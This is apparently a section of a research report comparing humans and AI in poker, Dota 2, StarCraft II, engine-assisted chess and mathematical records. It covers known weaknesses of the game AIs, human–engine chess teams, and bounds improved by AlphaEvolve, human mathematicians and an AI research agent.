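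The professionals won 732,713 chips, or 9.16 big blinds (compulsory bets, here 100 chips each) per 100 hands. Ganzfried (2015) reports in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the win was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%. Claudico had not matched the best people, so it was not a strong AI system as defined earlier. The match is relevant here because Ganzfried, who helped to build Claudico, went through its mistakes in detail.

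Claudico already rounded at random. With A and B as the nearest sizes on its list below and above the real bet x, all as fractions of the pot, it read the bet as A with probability

(B − x)(1 + A) / ((B − A)(1 + x))

In Ganzfried's example, an opponent bets 100 into a pot of 500, so x is 0.2. If the nearest options are no bet and a bet of a quarter of the pot, the formula gives a probability of 0.05 / (0.25 × 1.2), or one in six, that Claudico acted as if the opponent had not bet.

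Random rounding makes the program harder to exploit, but the program still gets the pot size wrong, and the error can grow as the hand continues. In one hand, Claudico folded an ace and a four after putting in about 10,000 of its 20,000 chips, because it had recorded putting in about 7,000. It needed roughly a 25% chance of winning to justify calling and had about 33% against its opponent's hand. In another, a professional raised by slightly less than the smallest size on Claudico's list. The program had about a 3% chance of treating the raise as a call, and it did. It later folded a good hand with about three quarters of its chips already in the pot.

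Polk reviewed the log files with Ganzfried afterwards and agreed that both plays would have been reasonable if the pot had matched Claudico's estimate of its size. Polk seemed to regard this error as the program's biggest weakness. Players who know about such a weakness can try to trigger it, so even rare mistakes can become expensive.

The experts were less reliable about another supposed weakness. Claudico sometimes bluffed by betting many times the size of the pot, without properly considering which cards made the bluff likely to work. Polk thought this was a significant flaw, and the developers came to agree during the match and removed the largest bets from part of the program. Kim later told Ganzfried that the players' own analysis had shown Claudico making a profit on those bets.

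Claudico's successor Libratus played four professionals, including Kim and Les, over 20 days in January 2017. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands. Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* gives the probability of such a result by luck as 0.0002, treating the hands as independent.

Libratus largely stopped rounding in the last two betting rounds. When an opponent bet an unlisted amount, it computed a new strategy for the rest of that hand that included the actual bet. Brown and Sandholm tested the method on a small version of poker in which they could calculate how much a perfect opponent would win. The program lost 146.5 big blinds per 100 hands to such an opponent with rounding and 11.9 with the new method.

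In the first two rounds, there was usually too much of the game left to compute, so Libratus still rounded bets to listed sizes, but the list was much denser. Each day the program recorded which unlisted bets the four professionals had used most in the first round and how far those bets were from the nearest listed size. For the overnight repairs, it picked a few of these bets, computed responses to them, and by morning added those for which the calculation had settled. In *Libratus*, Brown and Sandholm describe the effect as a gradual reduction in rounding error over the competition.

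The professionals were still finding gaps, but Libratus could now close a gap within a day. It used its opponents' bets only to decide where to focus its computing time, not to model their habits, and the new answers worked against anyone. Searching for gaps had helped people beat Claudico, but now it was also helping Libratus improve.

People seem to have found only a small part of the earlier programs' weaknesses. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) reports tests of Hyperborean, a strong program from 2014, against a simple exploiting program that could consult its opponent's strategy. The exploiter won up to 467.5 big blinds per 100 hands. A player who folded every hand would lose an average of only 75 in compulsory bets.

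### Four days of open play in Dota 2

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's main building, the Ancient. OpenAI Five, a team of five AI players trained by self-play, beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. OpenAI then let anyone play it online from 18 to 21 April, partly to find out whether unusual play could beat it consistently.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. The percentage includes 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some before the fighting had started. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%. It played with only 17 of Dota 2's 117 characters and without several items, so these results do not cover the whole game.

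The first human win came after 459 games, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. The winners were Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. Most of the 115 players who beat the system were experts in the game's top rank. Players also shared what they learned on Reddit and Discord, so it is hard to credit any idea to one team.

One team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row. According to ONE Esports, the team avoided large fights, at which OpenAI Five was very good, and spread out to attack along different paths. They intercepted OpenAI Five's computer-controlled soldiers, because buildings take much less damage when no enemy soldiers are near. They used invisibility, which OpenAI Five handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. They also bought items that damage buildings quickly, and OpenAI Five was slow to defend its Ancient.

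Ten wins in a row are hard to explain without a repeatable method. A team with an even chance in each game would win ten straight only about once in a thousand attempts, and the overall record suggests that very few teams had close to an even chance. Greg Brockman of OpenAI said that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against ordinary game bots, which may still be true if the method was not easy.

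WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched learning off, so the system could not adapt to the method during the event. Brockman expected that more training could fix the trouble with invisibility, but not the weaknesses in parts of the system that followed hand-written rules, such as buying items. Neither prediction was tested publicly. The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019) had already reported the system's retirement after the OG match. In May and June, OpenAI trained a new version that beat the old one in over 98% of games, but that is weak evidence of how it would have done against the team with ten wins.

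An earlier human win looks similar but did not involve a blind spot, because the AI correctly evaluated its position as bad. In August 2018, OpenAI Five won two games against a team of strong players. For the third, the organisers let the audience choose the system's characters, and the audience deliberately chose a bad combination. OpenAI reported that the system estimated its chance of winning at 2.9% before the game began, and it lost.

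### MaNa against AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build an economy and an army in real time. It won five private games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch (TLO) and Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa). DeepMind showed some of these games in a broadcast in January 2019. MaNa then won one more game, played live, which brought AlphaStar's overall record to 10–1.

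MaNa scouted carefully and built an army of Immortals, which do well against the Stalkers AlphaStar relied on. He also sent a transport to attack AlphaStar's base from another side, and AlphaStar kept turning its army back to defend.

But the live opponent was a different version of AlphaStar. The earlier versions received information from all the visible parts of the map at once. The new one had to move a camera around, as people do, and had trained for only seven days, according to Gadgets 360. DeepMind said it was almost as strong by its internal ratings, but Packt Hub notes that the team had not had time to test it against a professional. MaNa had also already played five games against AlphaStar, although DeepMind had used a slightly different version in each. His win could have come from the camera, the short training, his experience or the transport attack, and one game is not enough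 to tell which. It is also unclear whether this version counted as a strong AI system.

OpenAI pointed out in April 2019 that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five had both beaten good professionals in private and then lost their live professional matches.

### Positions built to defeat engines

A player who cannot beat an engine over a whole game may still judge a particular position better. Chess composers have deliberately looked for such positions and found many among fortresses, in which the weaker side arranges its pieces so that the stronger side cannot break through, however many extra pieces it has. A person can often see that nothing will get past a locked chain of pawns, while an engine may search thousands of harmless moves and still count the extra pieces as an advantage.

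The mathematician Roger Penrose popularised an extreme example in 2017. Black has a huge material advantage, but locked pawns confine the major pieces, and all of Black's bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping its king on light squares.

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a quickly trained and relatively weak version of AlphaZero on 53 fortresses and positions of this kind. It solved under 4% of them when searching a million continuations per position. After it played practice games against itself from the same positions, without being given the answers, it solved 96%. So the engine could learn the positions by trial and error, but its ordinary self-play had hardly ever produced them.

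It is less clear how much the engine learned about fortresses in general. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on a random part of the collection, it solved 88% of the remaining positions, but when they trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on another, it solved about 12%. A person who understands why one fortress holds can usually apply the idea to a rather different one, but the engine apparently could not.

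They also tried using other AI players, instead of people, as a source of alternative moves. They trained ten AlphaZero players within one network and rewarded nine of them for reaching different positions from the others. Between them, the ten found more solutions than a single AlphaZero did, and a rule based on each player's search results was fairly good at choosing which player to use. The team was also about 50 rating points stronger than the single AlphaZero in ordinary games. If a person mainly helps an engine by looking at the position differently, other engines may be able to provide some of that help.

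Plaskett's puzzle is difficult for people too. Gijs van Breukelen composed it in 1970, and the English grandmaster Jim Plaskett showed it to players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987. Several leading grandmasters failed to solve it, but Mikhail Tal, a former world champion, worked it out during a break in a park. In the solution, White gives up a knight while already well behind in material, and several pawns promote to pieces weaker than a queen. The win takes about 15 moves.

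In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) gave the puzzle to Stockfish 14 on an ordinary processor. After 77 seconds, the engine rated Black ahead by nearly three pawns and did not have the winning first move among its top five. It found the move after 18 minutes. It needed 24 minutes for a version that corrects a flaw in the original checkmate. Stockfish saves time by searching unpromising moves less deeply, and a knight sacrifice from a losing position looks very unpromising.

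Leela Chess Zero did not solve the corrected version after examining 60 million positions, 92.5% of which followed a wrong first move. When Maharaj and colleagues gave it the right first move, it found the checkmate after another 5.5 million positions, whereas Stockfish needed about 500 million from the same point. One move from a person would therefore have been enough for Leela to solve it, although by 2021 Stockfish could also have supplied that move.

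People also start these puzzles with information they wouldn't have in an ordinary game. A grandmaster who is shown a composed position knows that it contains something surprising, and usually whether White should win or draw, and so has a good reason to examine a sacrifice that looks absurd.

The published puzzles should be easier for current engines, because engine evaluations have improved since these tests and developers know the famous examples. Zahavy and colleagues observed that the positions engines misjudge were becoming rarer, and they saw no fundamental obstacle to solving the rest. A newly composed fortress would be a fairer test of a 2026 engine than the Penrose position, which has been public for nine years.

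### How common are blind spots?

These cases show that engines had blind spots, but not how common those blind spots were. Composers chose their positions because engines got them wrong, so AlphaZero's 96% failure rate on the fortress collection reflects the composers' skill at finding such positions. It is almost no evidence of how often AlphaZero goes wrong in ordinary games.

OpenAI's public event comes closer because it counted every game. But the AI's 42 losses probably include some games that good players won through ordinary good play. Four days may also be too short to find a difficult exploit, since KataGo's problem with rings survived years of public use.

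A real estimate would need a random sample of positions with known correct answers. Chess has complete answers only for endings with seven pieces or fewer. The full games of chess, Go and Dota 2 have no answer key for checking either the engine or a person who disagrees with it.

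## Tournament records of human–engine teams in chess

In freestyle and correspondence chess, people play with the help of an engine, whereas Lee Sedol and MaNa played against a machine. These human–engine teams, called centaurs, mostly play against other centaurs and sometimes against an engine playing alone. Their record begins in 1998 and is the longest for human–AI teams on any task. The games between centaurs and lone engines are especially useful because they compare a human–AI team directly with AI alone.

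### Kasparov's experiment and two amateurs

After losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov proposed Advanced Chess, in which grandmasters play each other with a computer at hand. He tried it against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. Six games are too few to show that the computers narrowed the gap, but it is plausible that they did, because much of Kasparov's advantage lay in calculating tactics and the engines now did that for both players.

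No engine played alone in León, so the match could not show whether a centaur was better than its engine. The freestyle tournaments allowed that comparison because entrants could leave an engine to play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight of these tournaments on an online chess server from 2005 to 2008, with prizes of $16,000 or more. Entrants could also use any program, computer or human adviser. Each player usually had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

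Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first event under the name ZackS, beating grandmasters who also had computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their US ratings as 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. Some spectators had suspected that Kasparov was secretly behind the team.

Stephen and Cramton (2005), in *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth*, describe using three ordinary computers and commercially available engines, mainly Shredder 8 and Fritz 8. For each move, they usually picked up to three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. Each then analysed different lines, and when one found something promising, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations. They had also studied how each engine tended to misjudge certain types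 of position.

Much of their success came from preparation. Before the decisive game of the final, against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of online engine games. On move 16 the team played a pawn advance that he had found in a recent correspondence game, in a position that opening books listed as fine for Black. On move 23 they rejected the first choice of almost every engine and played a queen move that forced Dobrov to misplace his queen. They had more trouble in complicated positions, and nearly lost an earlier match because an hour was not enough to resolve their doubts in such positions.

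In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov drew the general lesson from ZackS's win that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process.

There is fairly good evidence that chess strength mattered less than skill with engines. About 20 titled players entered the sixth event, in 2007, and none of the grandmasters scored the 5.5 points out of 8 needed to qualify for the final. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) studied ordinary, centaur and engine-only tournaments and found that skill at playing with an engine was unrelated or even negatively related to traditional chess ability. Strong players may overrule an engine too readily, but this explanation is a guess.

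But Kasparov's lesson is based largely on one knockout tournament, and ZackS did not dominate later events. By July 2007 the team had played 65 rated freestyle games and stood 33rd on the freestyle rating list, more than 120 points below the leading regular team. It still ranked above several grandmasters who had entered, and Cramton reached the final of the eighth event under another name. ZackS's process was therefore good, but the amateurs probably also had some luck in 2005.

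### Engines that entered alone

Engines playing without human help did badly at first. Two machines running the engine Hydra, on 16 and 32 processors, failed to reach the quarter-finals of a 2005 Freestyle tournament, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005). Only one unaided engine reached them. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* describes it as "completely outclassed" by a grandmaster with a lesser machine.

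An engine-only entry finished first in a qualifying tournament two years later. Nickel (2007), in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*, reports that Mission Control scored five wins and three draws among 112 participants in the sixth event. It ran the engine Rybka on 32 processors, when four or eight counted as high-end. About half the entrants let their engines play automatically, and so did five of the ten qualifiers. Having a person choose the moves therefore made no visible difference to the chance of qualifying in that tournament.

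In the final, however, Mission Control scored 4 points out of 9 and came sixth, and three other engine-only qualifiers came seventh, eighth and tenth. A team led by Vasik Rajlich, Rybka's programmer, won with 6 points. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in these events and reported on them, had written beforehand that Mission Control could become the first engine-only champion, which implies that none of the first five events had produced one.

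Mission Control's first-round loss shows what the human players could add. Its opponent, Flyingfatman, chose a sharp opening and on move 21 played a fairly new move that was not in the engine's stored openings. The engine kept playing quickly when it should have used more time. On move 24, after a short analysis with its own engine, Flyingfatman made a quiet bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, estimates that this sacrifice was still beyond the search horizon of Mission Control's engine at that point. Two moves later, Mission Control used 11 minutes and then resigned. It met the same opening in round seven, varied on move 17, and drew.

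Preparation probably explains much of the difference between the qualifier and the final. In the qualifier, players learned who they were playing only shortly before each game, and Mission Control was new under that name. By the final, everyone knew about it and had three weeks to choose openings against it. Nickel later observed that centaurs generally did better against engines in all-play-all finals than in open tournaments.

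The labels in the table of results are also less clear-cut than they appear. Klosterfrau, one of three teams that tied for second place in the final, had a person choosing the moves in only two of its nine games. Flyingfatman had played most of the qualifier with the engine alone. A team could therefore finish near the top with little human involvement during play, provided it had a good opening book, which is itself a human choice made in advance.

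### Comparing the moves

Tournament places depend on pairings, and Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, tried to get around this by grading the moves themselves. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, which Regan produced in 2013, covers 850 performances by entrants in the eight PAL events, each with at least 100 moves. It compares them with 849 performances by engines in computer-only events from the same years. Regan had the engine Stockfish 4 analyse every position to a depth of 19 and calculated three measures:

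- **Move matching** is the percentage of moves that were Stockfish's first choice.
- **Raw error** is the average amount by which a move was worse than Stockfish's choice, in Stockfish's own evaluation. If its best move leaves a player 0.5 pawns ahead and the move played leaves the player 0.3 ahead, the error is 0.2.
- **Scaled error** counts the same loss for less when one side is already well ahead, because players make larger raw errors in such positions.

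The freestyle entrants took 8 of the top 10 places for move matching, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Two equally good groups would each have taken about half. On raw and scaled error, the freestyle entrants took slightly less than half of the top places.

These results are compatible because move matching doesn't measure the size of a mistake. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves out of 100 and loses 0.10 pawns on each of the others, for an average error of 0.03 pawns per move. An engine that matches on 60 moves but loses 0.05 pawns on each of the others has a lower average error, 0.02.

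Average error is closer to what matters in a game, so the study is weaker support for centaurs than the figure of 85 out of 100 suggests. The study may also be slightly unfair to centaurs, because the engines with the lowest average error were playing test matches that gave each side two hours for its first 40 moves, considerably more time than most freestyle games allowed.

Grading the moves with an engine also favors play that resembles the engine's own. In an earlier version of the study, Regan had used Rybka 3, and many of the freestyle teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Switching to Stockfish 4 reduced this bias, since only an ancestor of it existed when the games took place. But the switch could still have favored teams that consulted several engines and played the move most of them rated best, because Stockfish would probably rate that move highly too.

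A different bias works against centaurs. Stockfish 4 rarely spent more than 20 seconds on a move, much less than the players had. If a person found a move whose benefit lay deeper than Stockfish searched, the analysis would have recorded it as an error. Regan replies that even a fast analysis can measure the overall quality of play. That is probably right for ordinary moves, but much less convincing for the rare moves where a person improves on an engine.

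### The 2014 tournament

Engines were far stronger by the time of the Freestyle Battle, a 2014 online round robin of 30 invited players. Before each round, entrants could choose to play as a centaur or leave the game to an engine. *The Freestyle Battle 2014* (Nickel, 2014) gives the totals after 18 of the 29 rounds. Centaurs had won 24 games against lone engines, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5.

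Centaurs had White in 54 of these 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black, so with equal numbers of each color they would have scored about 54%. Even if centaurs and lone engines were equally good, one side or the other would lead by that much in roughly one such sample in eight. The result therefore suggests a small human advantage but does not establish one.

Centaurs scored 58% against the engines available to everyone, but hardware could cancel this advantage. Two entrants from Abu Dhabi used a private engine on unusually powerful machines, and it won four games against centaurs, lost four and drew 22.

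According to Nickel, a person could still decide when to think longer, compare several engines, choose between moves that an engine rated equally, aim for positions that the opposing engine played badly, and analyze critical lines more deeply. But people lost time entering moves and made mistakes with the software, while a lone engine could use every second, including its opponent's thinking time. The centaurs had White in 20 of their 24 wins, and Nickel concludes that they relied mainly on opening advantages.

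In one game, pushing the analysis deeper could have turned a draw into a win. Erdogan Günes, playing Black, had to choose between a queen check and a simpler rook move, which his engines rated about equal. He trusted them, played the rook move and drew. The check would have won because of a rook sacrifice whose benefit came about ten moves later. Houdini, then one of the top engines, needed 80 minutes to rate the check higher, and Stockfish needed three minutes. But if someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the sacrifice in about half a minute. Günes could have found the win by directing the engine to the right position, without seeing the sacrifice himself.

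Draws were already becoming a problem for the format. ChessBase reported that 55% of games in the 2008 qualifier ended in draws, up from about 50% in earlier events. In 2014, the figure was 67% overall and 72.5% in games between two centaurs.

### Correspondence chess

People have much more time to improve on an engine in correspondence chess, where the standard time limit is 50 days for every ten moves. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and practically every serious player uses them.

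World Championship finals in correspondence chess used to produce clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth, in the 1960s, with 12 more wins than losses. In ICCF's *World Championship 24 Final*, which began in 2009, Marjan Šemrl won with six wins and ten draws. The winner of the 29th final, which began in 2015, had only three wins, according to ICCF's *World Championship 29 Final*. Three players shared the 31st title.

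Jon Edwards, an American who won the 32nd final in 2022, has written the fullest account of what a person could contribute over this period. His *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) begins with a game against Carlos Cruzado Duenas, which reached a position that a specialist book had covered in 2014. Engines of the time rated castling highest because it led to an ending with an extra pawn, but Black could block that pawn on the dark squares and draw. Edwards moved a rook instead and reached a different ending, which he won on move 77. The engines could not search far enough ahead to distinguish the two endings, but Edwards could judge them by their type.

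In 2017 he beat Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion, with another prepared move. Edwards's bishop move on move 12 appeared to lose a knight, but four moves later the same bishop could capture a pawn next to Black's king and start a winning attack. Edwards had written a book about this type of sacrifice, so he knew what to look for. He recalls in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (Edwards, 2023) that engines rejected the bishop move for days but confirmed the win once he made them analyse the position after the sacrifice. The former world champion Viswanathan Anand reached the same position a month after the game and played a different move.

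This is probably the best documented case of a person improving on a strong engine's choice in a real game. Still, Edwards attributes his win over Lobanov partly to better hardware, since Russian players had trouble getting powerful computers. And the result depended on Lobanov's engine missing the move as well.

A third game, against Sergey Osipov in the 32nd final, is harder to interpret. Edwards locked the pawns and planned to force one of Black's pawns forward, square by square, until he could break through on the other side of the board. His engines rated a dozen or more moves as equal throughout, even after runs of five days or longer, so they did not help him choose a plan. He needed nearly 40 moves to force the pawn forward one square. Forcing it further would have taken so long that Osipov could have claimed a draw under the fifty-move rule. Edwards tried another route, and the game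 was drawn after 119 moves.

Edwards says engines could not find the plan. That may well be true, as with the fortresses that engines misjudged for similar reasons, but it does not mean the plan was good. The engines may have rated all those moves as equal because they all led to a draw. Osipov also had engines and played a defence that Edwards called amazing.

Edwards won the title with two wins and 14 draws, finishing a quarter of a tie-break point ahead of three others with the same score. Neither win is evidence of human planning. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) found that one opponent had made a trivial blunder, apparently by entering the wrong move, and that the other had forfeited nearly all his games. Excluding the player who forfeited, the results table shows four decisive games out of 120, including the one with the blunder. The Spectator counted only one of the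 four as an ordinary win.

The 33rd final, which began in 2022, seems to have had no games won through play. Uski (2023), in *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, reported 55 draws and no wins as of November 2023. Nine wins appeared after one of the players, the three-time champion Aleksandr Dronov, died on 7 December. A later count in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, lists 126 draws. With 17 players, the final had 136 games, which leaves ten. These are probably Dronov's unfinished games, which the federation would have awarded to his opponents. The same discussion lists 13 draws and no wins early in the 34th final, which began in 2024.

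### What the draws mean

A participant in the Lichess discussion argued that people no longer add anything, citing the 2024 Candidates tournament, a stage below the final, which had 136 draws and one decisive game. The loser of that game had played a move that gave up more than a pawn in value and was not among the engine's top five. In another recent game, from a qualifier, a player lost after a blunder that even a weak engine running in a web browser spotted at once. In such cases the person made the team worse than the engine alone.

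Other players think that people still contribute, but that their contribution no longer affects the score because chess is a draw with good play. Engine championships provide some support for this view. Strong engines nearly always draw each other from the normal starting position, so the organisers start games from openings in which White has about an even chance of winning. Each engine plays each opening once with White and once with Black, and the better engine sometimes wins one game and draws the other. This shows a difference in strength that ordinary games do not reveal. The people in the correspondence finals could also differ in strength without it affecting their results.

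The remaining possibility is that successful players contribute mainly patience and computing power. Edwards had two servers that could together examine nearly 100 million positions a second, and he recommends retiring before attempting chess at this level. By The Spectator's account, he spent thousands of hours trying to win the game against Osipov. This report counts choosing which lines the engine analyses as a human contribution, but not buying a faster computer, because the engine alone could run on the same computer. Edwards's win against Lobanov shows that the choice of lines could once decide a game.

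The results since 2022 rule out a human contribution large enough to win games regularly against other well-equipped players from the normal starting position, but they don't show whether people add a little or nothing. The simplest test would be to enter an unassisted engine in a correspondence tournament, but a participant in the Lichess discussion knew of nobody willing to take the trouble. Human–AI collaboration is also among the less explored topics in chess research, according to Ciancarini and Pareschi's review of 84 groups of studies from 2023 to 2026.

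In November 2025, the ICCF was running an experimental tournament for players rated around 2500, with unbalanced openings like those in engine championships (Uski, 2025, *ICCF tries to value draws*). Harvey Williamson, one of the players, welcomed an event in which 99% of the games would not be draws. Wins would show that some entries are better than others, but the difference could still come from hardware. To measure what the people add, the federation would have to include engines playing alone on comparable machines.

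### When the advantage ended

The human advantage in engine-assisted chess probably ended between 2014 and 2022, and earlier in games lasting a few hours than in correspondence games. In the shorter games, human–engine teams clearly led lone engines in the 2007 final and had at most a small lead in 2014. In correspondence chess, Edwards was still finding winning moves in 2017 that engines rejected, but there was no sign of anyone doing so in the final that began in 2022.

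The length of the contribution period also depends on when engines passed the best human players. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, but Kramnik drew with Deep Fritz in 2002, and there was still real doubt that engines were stronger until Deep Fritz beat him 4–2 in 2006. If the last documented human improvement is Edwards's win against Lobanov in 2017, the period lasted 20 years counting from 1997, or 11 counting from 2006.

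Better engines are the main reason it ended, and Edwards singles out the arrival of neural networks. Faster hardware had already begun to close the gap. In 2014 Nickel noted that ordinary four-core computers now played without error many endings that engines had previously got wrong. As engines calculated further ahead, fewer human plans extended past what they could see.

People also lost the advantage of knowing more than their opponents. Players can now consult shared databases of engine analysis for almost any opening, and complete tables for the simplest endings. The ICCF publishes new games every month, so a successful surprise like the one against Lobanov soon becomes common knowledge. Edwards found that his opponents in the final had dropped the weaker openings he had exploited in earlier rounds.

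The exact date is uncertain partly because few large tournaments offered the best comparison, centaurs against lone engines, after the PAL series ended in 2008. Correspondence finals don't offer it either, because every entrant is a person with an engine. A small human advantage could have lasted several years after 2014 without appearing in tournament results.

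## Case reports from mathematics

A correspondence chess player who improves slightly on the engine usually still draws, so the improvement doesn't show in the results. Mathematical records are easier to judge because a proof settles whether the new value is better. Credit is harder to assign, because each case below needed an idea, a search and a check, and people and machines split these jobs in different ways.

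### The sums-and-differences record

The problem on which Gerbicz and Zheng beat AlphaEvolve concerns two finite sets of whole numbers, A and B. The set A + B contains every number you can get by adding a member of A to a member of B, and A − B contains every number you can get by subtracting. There are usually more differences than sums, because 1 + 3 equals 3 + 1 but 1 − 3 does not equal 3 − 1. The question is how lopsided this can get. Writing |A| for the number of members of A, mathematicians want the largest exponent θ for which arbitrarily large sets satisfy

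|A + B| ≤ K|A| and |A − B| ≥ c|A + B|^θ

for some constants K and c. Nobody knows the exact value of θ, but it cannot exceed 4/3.

In 2007 Katalin Gyarmati, François Hennecart and Imre Ruzsa turned this into a search for a single set. They proved that any finite set U of non-negative whole numbers that includes zero gives a bound:

θ ≥ 1 + log(|U − U| / |U + U|) / log(2·max U + 1)

If U = {0, 1, 3}, the differences are the seven numbers from −3 to 3, and the sums are the six numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The largest member is 3, so the last term is log 7, and θ ≥ 1 + log(7/6)/log 7, or about 1.079. A better U has many more differences than sums but no very large members. The three mathematicians used a brute-force computer search to find {0, 1, 3, 6, 13, 17, 21}, which has 39 differences and 26 sums and gives a lower bound of about 1.108.

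They built larger sets by taking every list of m non-negative whole numbers whose total is at most L and turning each list into one number, with its entries as digits. In base 100, for example, (3, 5) becomes 305. The base has to be more than twice the largest possible entry, because otherwise adding two of these numbers could cause carrying, and different lists could give the same result. An entry could be as large as L, so they used a base of about 2L. With constructions of this kind, they reached 1.14465.

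AlphaEvolve searched for good sets instead of following the recipe. In the search mode that its users chose for this problem, a language model writes programs, and each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best set so far. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the system first found a set of 2,003 integers that gives 1.1479, and a longer run produced the set of 54,265 integers that gives 1.1584. Tao's online table of bounds, *The Gyamarti-Hennecart-Ruzsa sum-difference constant*, lists only the first of these values for AlphaEvolve.

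Gerbicz went back to the 2007 recipe and noticed that its base was larger than necessary. If m entries add up to at most L, their average is at most L/m, so large entries are rare, but the recipe used a base big enough to fit one in every digit position. Gerbicz capped each entry at a small number B, which makes a base of 2B + 1 sufficient. With m = 80, L = 64 and B = 5, the base falls from about 128 to 11, and the largest member of U has about half as many digits. The cap excludes some lists, but losing them weakens the bound only slightly because the bound depends only on logarithms.

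Gerbicz also never had to write the set out, because a formula counts its members:

number of lists = Σ (−1)^k · C(m, k) · C(m + L − k(B + 1), m)

Here C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from m, and k runs from 0 up to L/(B + 1). For m = 4, L = 8 and B = 3, there are 495 lists without the cap. For each of the four entries, we subtract the lists in which that entry is above 3, which takes away 280 in total. Six lists have two such entries and were subtracted twice, so we add them back once to get 495 − 280 + 6 = 221. Similar formulas count the sums and the differences. Gerbicz could therefore work with a set far too large for any computer to store, whereas just adding every pair in AlphaEvolve's final set takes about 1.5 billion additions.

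For the record, Gerbicz used m = 81,411, L = 65,536 and B = 5. The set has about 10^75,899.8 differences and 10^61,228.5 sums, and 2·max U + 1 is about 10^84,780.8. The bound is then

1 + (75,899.8 − 61,228.5) / 84,780.8 ≈ 1.17305

The method looks useless at small sizes. The set of 221 numbers gives only 1.0136, which is worse than {0, 1, 3}. A search that builds on the best-scoring sets so far would probably have discarded the method long before it gave good results.

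Zheng worked out what happens as m and L grow without limit. Exact counting is impossible in that limit, so Zheng used large deviation estimates, which describe how quickly the chance of an unusually small total shrinks as the lists get longer. A cap of 5 was best, followed closely by 6 and then 4. Gerbicz had predicted that larger sets would add less than 0.0001, and they added 0.000027. This way of building sets therefore leaves almost no room for improvement. Much larger gains will need another idea, and no choice of U can take the 2007 formula past 1.25.

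| Date | Who | Members of U | Bound on θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Gyarmati, Hennecart and Ruzsa | about 30,000 | 1.14465 |
| By May 2025 | AlphaEvolve, first set | 2,003 | 1.1479 |
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve, longer run | 54,265 | 1.1584 |
| May 2025 | Gerbicz | more than 10^43,546 | 1.173050 |
| June 2025 | Zheng | unlimited | 1.173077 |

The size for 2007 is Tao's rough figure. Neither Gerbicz nor Zheng mentions any help from AI. Gerbicz credits a free library for arithmetic with very large numbers, and Zheng used the commercial program MATLAB. That doesn't prove they had no AI help, but people seem to have supplied the idea, the search and the check. Zheng's value was still the best in Tao's table in April 2026, so their lead over AlphaEvolve lasted at least eleven months.

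### A related problem that an AI agent settled

In July 2026 Lin and Li (2026), in *Settling the Optimal Exponent Relating Sumsets and Difference Sets*, solved a problem that is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns a single set A and asks how far the sums can outgrow the differences, instead of the other way round. The measure is

C(A) = log(|A + A| / |A|) / log(|A − A| / |A|)

Mathematicians already knew that C(A) cannot exceed 2, and Lin and Li proved that it can come arbitrarily close to 2. Their result leaves the record for θ unchanged, but the history of their problem helps explain why AlphaEvolve fell short on θ.

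AlphaEvolve's users had reported raising the best value of C(A) from 1.0598, a figure from 1973, to 1.1219. But Lin and Li point out that David Penman and Matthew Wells had already reached 1.1259 in 2013, so AlphaEvolve never held the record. In Lin and Li's list of results, the first AI system to pass Penman and Wells is SimpleTES, which reached 1.1440 in April 2026.

Lin and Li used Hyra, an AI research agent from the Chinese company Tencent. Hyra first searched for explicit lists of numbers and raised its best value from about 1.14 to 1.21. The scoring program had to work through every number on a list, which limited how long the lists could be. Lin and Li then let the agent describe constructions in words and argue for them, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. After about 24 hours, Hyra had produced the construction that settles the problem. Lin and Li checked and corrected the argument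 and wrote up the proof themselves. They also had GPT-5.6 Sol translate it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs.

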